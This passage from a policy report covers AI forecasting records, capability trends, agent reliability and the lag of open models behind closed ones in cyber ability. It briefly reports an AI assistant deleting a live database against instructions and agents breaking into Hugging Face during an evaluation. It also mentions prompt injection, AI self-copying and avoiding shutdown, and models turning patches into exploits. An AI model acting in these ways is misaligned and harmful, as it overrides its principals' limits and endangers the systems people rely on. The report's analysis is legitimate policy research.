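| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each group's errors on the four results were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'.

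The experts may have done better on AI because they understood the field, or because specialists tend to expect more from technology in general, which happened to be right for AI. The climate questions give some support to the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

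Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The success of the no-change rule is therefore weak evidence for planning around AI's present capabilities. AI benchmark scores rose faster than the forecasters expected, so a rule that expected no progress would have been even less accurate.

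The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. A government that wants forecasts of many quantities should therefore start with simple trends and ask anyone who departs from them to explain why.

So far, the tournament gives decision-makers little help in judging whether the people who were right about 2025 are more reliable about 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run and long-run forecasting skill may still be related, since 38 questions is a small sample and many of them had nothing to do with AI. But decision-makers can't use these results to choose between the experts' 3% chance of extinction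 through AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants discussed their disagreements for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they no longer expect to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The explanation is plausible, but those participants could simply have believed that the danger lies far ahead.

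In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to make the disagreement testable. It recruited 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is more useful to a government than another average of the two groups' forecasts, because it identifies what to watch.

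The next large set of tournament questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Both groups' forecasts were too low for all four AI results above, so these figures may also be too low, though "general intelligence" is much harder to define than a test score.

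### Trends and scenarios since 2025

METR's projections have been tested for less time, but one rough check is possible. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Doubling every 207 days, METR's long-run rate, would have raised that to about five hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about ten. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, which may account for part of the difference.

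The slower trend was off by a factor of about 2.4, which many plans could tolerate. But if the error kept growing at the same rate for three years, it would reach a factor of about 22. The better forecast came from the shorter stretch of data, which had seemed less trustworthy because it included few models. That is a reason to take recent acceleration seriously, but Kurzweil's record shows the risk of always preferring the fastest recent trend.

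Scenarios such as *AI 2027* are harder to grade. On the AI Policy Pod, Wildeford called it excellent and meticulous but also agreed with people who call it science fiction, because it makes many claims that each depend on earlier ones. If a scenario makes 20 claims and each has a 90% chance of coming true given the ones before it, there is a 12% chance that all 20 come true (0.9²⁰). At least one wrong detail is therefore very likely, and is weak evidence about whether the scenario was worth preparing for.

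It is fairer to grade the measurable parts separately, by how far each is ahead of or behind the scenario. Naam and thezvi reach very different verdicts on *AI 2027*, perhaps because Naam grades its projected task lengths and thezvi grades its projected pace of AI research. Both could be right, since AI could speed up research on schedule while remaining far less reliable at long tasks than the scenario assumes. Neither tests the scenario's claims about politics.

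### From technology to its consequences

Arb's grades for predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein also show which kinds tend to come true. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports totals for the first kind and for both kinds together, so subtraction gives the results for the second. The table leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

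| Writer | Technology alone | Technology and the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on predictions about technology alone, and this would still be true if Arb had counted every ambiguous case as wrong. The sample is small for everyone except Clarke, and his gap is the narrowest. But other forecasters have had the same difficulty. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. According to Luu, Dixon also expected digital technologies and mobile phones to spread much faster than they did, which should have made him doubt that people would want the extra lines. Narayanan and Kapoor saw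 the same gap in Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI.

Forecasts of dated events fall somewhere in between. Experts are fairly good at naming events that will eventually happen, but a government that needs three years to prepare also needs the date. Both groups in the tournament were far too cautious about the Olympiad gold medal, although it was only three years away and clearly defined. Trends in steadily measured quantities have the best record of the three, at least over a few years and until a change in policy, investment or the technology itself breaks them.

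To decide the size of a cyber response service, ministers most need a forecast of how many serious incidents public bodies will suffer in 2029, but this kind of forecast has the worst record. The number depends on attackers' motives and organisations' defences as well as on AI. Projected time horizons are more reliable, but someone still has to guess how many attacks they imply. Ministers need less guesswork when they can tie a policy directly to a capability. For example, they can use a forecast of when AI models will be able to run a whole cyberattack to decide when AI companies should start testing for that ability, without knowing how many criminals will use it.

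## Whether what holds for today's systems holds for later ones

Anyone who bases a plan on today's AI systems assumes that later ones will be similar in the ways that matter to the plan. Erdil thinks this assumption has repeatedly misled well-informed people. He cites a series of expert descriptions of AI that were fair when written but out of date within a decade.

### Descriptions that went out of date

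In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do a task only if a programmer can write rules for every case, so they expected computers to do best at problems where success can be measured. Over the next decade developers turned to neural networks that learn from data. Large language models now do many tasks even though nobody understands their internal computations.

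Part of Frey and Osborne's 2013 description still holds, but for a different reason. Erdil notes that clear criteria for success still help because developers can use them to train a model by rewarding good results. A reader who concluded from Frey and Osborne that AI would do best at work a computer can check would have been roughly right about software in 2026, but badly wrong to conclude that AI could never do what programmers can't spell out.

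Between 2012 and 2019 the leading method in AI was supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. *Prediction Machines* concluded that AI would make prediction cheap and that people would use it in surprising new places. Generative AI, which produces text and images, came afterwards. The book's conclusion still held in a technical sense, since language models learn by predicting the next word, but few readers would have guessed that predicting words could produce working computer programs.

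In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which Erdil considers the most prominent abilities of 2025.

Erdil chose these examples knowing how they had turned out, and he does not count the descriptions that lasted. The examples show that a good description can fail within ten years, but not how often this happens. His preferred alternative, reasoning from the resources of the human brain, doesn't have much of a record yet either. He says the most famous forecast made this way is perhaps Kurzweil's from 1999, which predicted human-level AI in 2029, a date still in the future.

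### Acemoglu's estimate of the economic effect

Erdil thinks Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has made the same mistake more recently. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, assumes that AI raises productivity by making individual tasks cheaper, so the gain for the whole economy depends on the share of tasks affected and the average saving on each. An abstract of the 2024 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the increase in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at no more than 0.71% over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, gives this as about 0.06% a year and contrasts it with the immense effects many other academic economists predict.

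Erdil rebuilds the estimate from four inputs. Language models could help automate about 20% of US tasks, measured by wages. A study of computer vision found that automation would be worth its cost for only 23% of the tasks it could handle. Multiplying the two gives the share of tasks affected:

0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.

On these tasks AI saves about 30% of the labour cost, and labour is about half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%. The same money then buys 1/0.85 times as much output, a productivity gain of 17.6%. The effect on the economy is

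4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%.

Multiplying 4.6% by the 15% saving itself gives 0.69%, which is closer to Acemoglu's own figure.

Labour's share of the cost depends little on how good AI is. The other three inputs reflect AI at about the time of the estimate, and the 23% is also based on a different kind of AI than the 20%. The table shows how the result changes when these inputs double.

| Change | Tasks affected | Productivity gain on them | Effect over ten years |
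|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 17.6% | 0.8% |
| AI can help with 40% of tasks | 9.2% | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| 46% of those are worth automating | 9.2% | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| AI saves 60% of the labour cost | 4.6% | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| All three | 18.4% | 42.9% | 7.9% |

The effect is still modest if any one input doubles, but it becomes about ten times as large if all three do. The method is meant for small changes, so the last row is only a rough guide. Better AI would probably raise all three inputs together, since a more capable model can do more tasks, do them more cheaply and save more labour on each.

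Acemoglu argues in defence that even 0.71% may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Some of the later effects, he says, will have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. He therefore allows for AI to take on new tasks but expects smaller gains from them. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks where the new tasks for people working with generative AI will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet."

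Erdil accepts the estimate as reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but objects that in ten years AI will do many things it can't do now, just as the AI of 2025 did things that Ng's table left out. He is probably right about capability. But Acemoglu was estimating economic effects, and Demirer and colleagues found that a 17-fold increase in code went with only 1.3 times as many software releases. The estimate could therefore prove nearly correct even if its description of AI is soon obsolete. A finance ministry can reasonably use it to forecast what roughly present-day AI will add to growth, but not as evidence that AI itself will change little.

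### What changes with scale, and what carries over

In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) gives a general explanation for why such descriptions go out of date. He borrows from the physicist Philip Anderson the idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce something different in kind, which he calls emergence. For example, scientists proposed translating languages by statistics in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. The idea became practical once researchers could afford to store millions of sentences. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars.

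Later examples are more abrupt. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could translate when given a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it to do so. In what is called grokking, a small network trained on logic or mathematics problems gets every training example right after 1,000 steps but fails on almost all new ones. After about 100,000 steps, its performance on new problems suddenly improves, and after a million it is nearly perfect. Anyone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

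Steinhardt dates four such changes to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If the pattern continues, trends should break more and more often, so he calls pure trend extrapolation "self-defeating". Four cases he picked himself can't establish that pattern. He admits that recent examples come to mind more easily, though he offers to bet on the conclusion. A better objection, from a commenter under *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, is that he gives no evidence that philosophical argument predicts these changes any better. Steinhardt replied that each approach has its own strengths. He thinks machine learning researchers rely about 95% on data and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and would like something closer to half and half.

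He still saw value in present measurements, arguing in a companion essay that some findings about neural networks have held through every change so far. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Networks have since changed in at least two fundamental ways, but every network he knew of was still vulnerable. Another finding, from about 2016, is that networks first trained on a lot of general data need fewer examples to learn a new task. This held as models grew and eventually led to models that learn from a handful of examples.

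He draws a comparison with biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Their work led to the discovery of the enzymes that genetic engineering depends on, although sceptics had thought such simple organisms could reveal little about complex ones. One reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about humans and had some idea what to look for, whereas aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two.

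The two essays are more compatible than they seem. A list of things AI can't do is usually a poor guide to the next system, because it shows only how far developers have got. A weakness is more likely to persist if it comes from how networks learn. Steinhardt concedes that the mechanism behind a lasting pattern is often obvious only in hindsight, so planners will sometimes misjudge which weaknesses are likely to last.

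### Capability and reliability

Narayanan expects AI systems to remain unreliable for some time, meaning that they can often do a task but can't be trusted to do it every time. He and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, debated this gap in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan pointed out that AI research tools, which write reports, were more useful than AI shopping agents, which spend money. A bad purchase does more harm than a bad paragraph, which wastes a minute of the user's time. He also thought that agents would have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work in real organisations, which takes time however quickly the underlying models improve.

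With colleagues at Princeton, he has since tried to measure the gap. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering, where a high average is not enough. They score an agent on whether it gets the same result each time, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how much harm it does when it fails. For a task on which the agent succeeds with frequency p, the consistency of its results is

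C = (2p − 1)².

Suppose two agents each succeed on average 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, so its consistency is 1, and a manager can learn which tasks to give it. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is only 0.36, and the manager has to check all its work.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability barely improved, and models from all the leading developers had similar scores. The study is the best evidence that the gap has lasted, although it comes from one party to the dispute and predates GPT-6 Astra.

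The formula may also hide some progress. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% success on every task keeps the same consistency score, 0.64, because predictable failure scores the same as predictable success. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, which is sensible for a buyer who already knows the accuracy. But agents can become more useful while such a measure stays flat.

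Cotra doubts that reliability has to improve slowly. She thinks the gap in reliability may come from one or two abilities that AI lacks, particularly noticing and correcting its own mistakes and learning from little data. If AI reached human level in these, developers would not need to remove errors one by one.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it also learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps go wrong, and it completes the task 90% of the time (0.998⁵⁰). One new skill would make an unreliable agent fairly dependable. The calculation assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes, which is possible when editing a draft but often not after making a payment or deleting a file. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the company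 Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Narayanan conceded that the gap could close quickly, though he thought it would most likely take a long time. Rabanser and colleagues have since named agents' ability to predict their own failures as one of the two areas that most need research. That ability is close to what Cotra has in mind, so a sharp improvement in it would be an early sign that she was right.

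### Gaps that closed and gaps that lasted

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly AI can improve at something it could barely do. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, on the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. A planner who concluded from the March score that AI couldn't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game would have been wrong within six months. Extending a straight line through earlier scores near zero would also have misled the planner. As Erdil points out, such a line can put success decades or centuries away simply because progress hasn't started.

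Paid work on a computer has changed more slowly. In March 2025 Erdil noted that no good benchmark of remote work existed and expected AI to do very badly on one. The closest evidence comes from Naam, who compared time horizons on tasks from Google's and OpenAI's own staff with METR's curve. Both were far shorter than the curve implied, and OpenAI's was also growing more slowly. These companies have strong reasons to make AI work for their own employees, so slow adoption can't easily explain the result.

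Narayanan and Erdil would both predict roughly this difference between the games and the office work. A model can play games millions of times at almost no cost, and a computer can score every move. Office tasks depend on knowledge of a particular organisation, and their results are harder to check. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient ways of thinking. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than economists have assumed, while perception and movement take longer.

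A planner can use this pattern without choosing a side. If AI can't do a task because it lacks practice or feedback, that limit can disappear within months once developers find a way to supply them. Cyberattacks on simulated networks are easy to practise and score, so a government should be wary of relying on AI's present limits in cyberattacks. It has better grounds to expect that in two years AI will still struggle to run a social work department, for example.

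### An assistant that works out of the box

Cotra asked whether Narayanan's thinking would shift if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said it would be "a big shift". When GPT-4 came out in 2023, people expected such agents within a week, but developers ran into unreliability, missing context, high costs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. If developers overcame all of these problems within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

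The closest candidate so far is OpenClaw, a free assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It manages calendars, summarises emails and sends reminders. After a post on a technology forum in late January, it drew two million visitors and millions of installations within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*, and hobbyists bought so many Mac Mini computers to run it that the machines sold out, showing clear demand for this kind of assistant.

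Users had to set up and host OpenClaw themselves, and many bought a separate machine to keep it away from their other data. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hundreds of servers running such assistants were visible online, and that an attacker in control of one could change what its owner saw. Prompt injection was still a threat, and a security researcher showed how easily an attacker could spread malicious software through OpenClaw's public add-on library. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) called the idea compelling but gave OpenClaw its "Caution" rating because of the security trade-offs. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Fortune (2026) that current agents were "little glimmers" of a possible future, and that some glimmers come to nothing.

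On the evidence up to spring 2026, developers had built a product that many people wanted but had not overcome the barriers on Narayanan's list. Prompt injection resembles the adversarial examples that Steinhardt expected to persist, which gives his view some support. The result favours Narayanan, though less clearly than if nobody had wanted the product. The test also set no error rate or security standard, so Cotra could point to the millions of installations and Narayanan to the warnings. A government that uses a test like this should decide beforehand how many errors it would tolerate and who will judge the result.

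The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a stronger conclusion from the slow progress of agents. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he announced that he would stop reacting to predictions because the effects of existing technology gave people enough to worry about. That is reasonable for a commentator, who can change his mind next month, but an official with a three-year project can't. One year without capable agents is weak evidence about whether they will exist by the project's third year.

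Narayanan named other evidence that would change his views. He would find it very convincing if developers built a real-world ability, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. An agent that reliably did such tasks but cost too much to sell would also persuade him, because he expects costs to fall. Cotra proposed looking inside AI companies to see whether staff were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that evidence of this would substantially change his views. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic was a step toward this kind of inspection, but its main findings were about the speed of research, not how much authority the company gives its models.

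### How much would evidence by 2030 settle?

Even good tests may do little to resolve disagreements about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions that would resolve them. In April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

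The Forecasting Research Institute scored each question by how much its answer would change a participant's forecast. In its example, someone called Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15%. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the question is useless for learning about her view. If she would instead go up to 10% after an attack, she should go down to about 1.8% without one, because her two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, have to average 3%. An attack would therefore change her forecast a lot, but most likely there will be no attack and her forecast will hardly change.

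One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which dominate public debate, were not strong. By this measure, a record score on ARC-AGI-3 or a disappointing year for AI assistants should barely change anyone's view of the risk of extinction.

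The sceptical and concerned groups largely agreed about AI's future capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

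The 5% figure is uncertain. It comes from 22 people's guesses about how they would react to future events, and people might react more strongly to a real demonstration than they expect. It also depends on how participants were found, since the concerned ones came through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute also points out that if a single question could settle the matter, the two groups would probably already disagree less.

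Still, the question about dangerous abilities mattered to both groups. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their minds, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without any. A government that pays for evaluations of dangerous abilities will therefore produce evidence that both groups accept as relevant, even if most of their disagreement remains.

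## How much warning there is, and how long preparation takes

Waiting for evidence is safe only if the warning lasts at least as long as the preparation takes, so a government needs estimates of both. Cotra and Narayanan debated AI progress in April 2025, and Cotra thought they differed most over how quickly, and with how little warning, serious risks would emerge. Neither had much data. Most of the relevant measurements have come since, and most of them concern cyberattacks.

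### Would outsiders see it coming?

Narayanan gave three reasons to expect enough warning. First, he thought progress would be continuous by default. Second, he thought researchers could make it more continuous by measuring the right things, and that if no early warning came, the most likely cause would be too little measurement. Third, he argued that policy would be in a very bad position without assuming continuity, because the argument for preparing for a sudden jump could also justify costly preparations for aliens who might land tomorrow. The third reason is grounds for hoping that progress will be continuous, but it isn't evidence that it will be.

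Cotra feared that AI companies would use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research, selling just enough to keep investors interested and putting off difficult products that would be much easier to build later. The public would then encounter very capable systems without having had time to get used to weaker ones. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected AI to do much of its learning in real use.

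Cotra then asked Narayanan about a hypothetical trial in which AI talked randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox, and helped them order DNA fragments and get past the sellers' identity checks. Would he support a pause in AI development until defences caught up? Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching. He would rather tighten controls on materials and buyers, though he said he had low confidence in this view. When Cotra asked what to do if the very first trial gave this result, he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be justified if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the capability away from attackers. A pause could do that only if open models, which anyone can download, were well behind the best closed ones.

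Governments might have to meet that last condition years in advance. Cotra said that if the trial took place in 2027, people might wish they had restricted open models in 2025. Narayanan saw some value in keeping the option of a pause, but he first wanted to know whether a lack of advice is what holds attackers back, and how restrictions compare with other defences. He also thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed steps against speculative risks. He noted that California's SB 1047 provoked a strong reaction even though it was a fairly weak bill.

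Narayanan and Cotra did agree on transparency. Narayanan strongly supported Cotra's proposal to let outsiders look inside AI companies, because regular information would let the rest of the world follow a change that might otherwise seem sudden. He also asked why anyone would campaign to restrict open models if they couldn't get even this milder measure adopted. But transparency gives more warning without making preparation faster, and companies that report late reduce that warning. If the response takes three years, learning of a danger six months earlier still leaves a long gap between the danger arriving and the response being ready.

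### The adaptation buffer

The amount of warning is easier to estimate for misuse by criminals and terrorists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that the cost of matching an AI capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to an imagined world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

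Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she therefore doubts that governments can permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading. But they can use the time before it spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to train infrastructure operators, plan for recovery from large attacks or stockpile protective equipment.

The buffer can start before any model has the capability, as soon as experts can clearly forecast it, so a good forecast gives earlier warning than tests of existing models. Governments can lengthen the buffer both by forecasting better and by delaying open releases. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

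The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts after a capability first appears. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimate the lag in general capability, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI) and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimate the lag in cyber capability.

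| Source | Capability | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson | General | Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (2026) | 6–7 months |

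How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on AISI's short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Its successor, GLM-5.3, beat leading American models on a benchmark for finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That result alone would suggest no lag, but Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Four to eight months seems a reasonable working estimate, though both ends are quite uncertain.

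Faster progress also shortens the buffer, even if open developers get no better at catching up. Suppose open models can always complete cyber tasks half as long as the best closed models can, which puts them one doubling behind. That lag is eight months under AISI's older estimate of the doubling time and 4.7 months under its February 2026 estimate. This may explain the narrowing that AISI measured, or open developers may have become better at catching up.

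Once a capability has spread, it can also become much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

A lag this short weakens the case for the pause that Cotra and Narayanan discussed. If the leading companies stopped work but open developers continued, attackers would probably have the capability within months anyway. The pause would gain more time only if it also covered the open developers, many of whom are in China.

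Developers can lengthen the buffer a little on their own. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Narayanan worries that holding models back can make societies more fragile, because defenders who never face weak models get no practice before a strong one escapes. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it barely applies to a two-week delay.

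The buffer does not protect against harm that comes directly from a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, and she is much less optimistic that societies could adapt to them in time.

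### Cyber capability in 2026

Governments have measured AI capabilities most in cyber, and the results kept exceeding their expectations. Two months after AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded.

OpenAI's risk ratings rose just as fast. In February 2026, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company treated a new model as "High" in cyber risk for the first time, as a precaution. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the top level. A government that started preparing at the first announcement would have had seven months, while one that waited until 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, would have had 25 days. The seven months are only a rough measure, because OpenAI sets and applies these levels itself.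 OpenAI also limited Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested as recently as June, never succeeded. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

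This counts somewhat against Narayanan's view, because AISI was measuring the right thing and was still surprised. AISI did have some warning, since it had reported in April that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6 Astra, which could take over a well-secured one, came out five months later. But AISI did not publish the Zero Energy result until three months after the release, so anyone who relied on its reports learned of the capability late.

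Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan had asked for regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like one the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016. Such contests would show whether attackers were gaining on defenders, which Zero Energy cannot show.

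Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That period covers most of what ministers could have known about AI when they approved the British cyber plan in January 2026. If open models match GPT-6 Astra four to seven months after its release, they will do so between January and April 2027. The plan's new unit will not operate at scale until two years after that. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so the match may come later. Some attackers already use AI. Engadget reported that by early December, an AI-powered hack had disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions for days.

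Official warning of AI's cyber risks may have come only about four months before those risks started to materialise. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, while arguments in Washington slowed preparations (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the moment when the risks started to materialise. However, a disclosed flaw is not yet an attack, and Lambert takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

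Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much a defender with early access to Mythos Preview can do in a few months. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win decisively.

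A fix protects people only once they have installed it. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster therefore doesn't help much unless Mozilla also sends out the fixes faster. Most organisations have less control over their timetable than Mozilla does. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

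### Laws and factories

Legislation takes much longer than any of these warnings allows. The table compares the British unit with duties and powers under the EU's AI Act, counted from the European Commission's proposal. The last two dates reflect a postponement that took effect in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

| Preparation | Start | Working | Lead time |
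|---|---|---|---|
| British cyber unit, basic functions | January 2026 | April 2027 | 15 months |
| British cyber unit, at scale | January 2026 | April 2029 | 39 months |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, first group | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 months |
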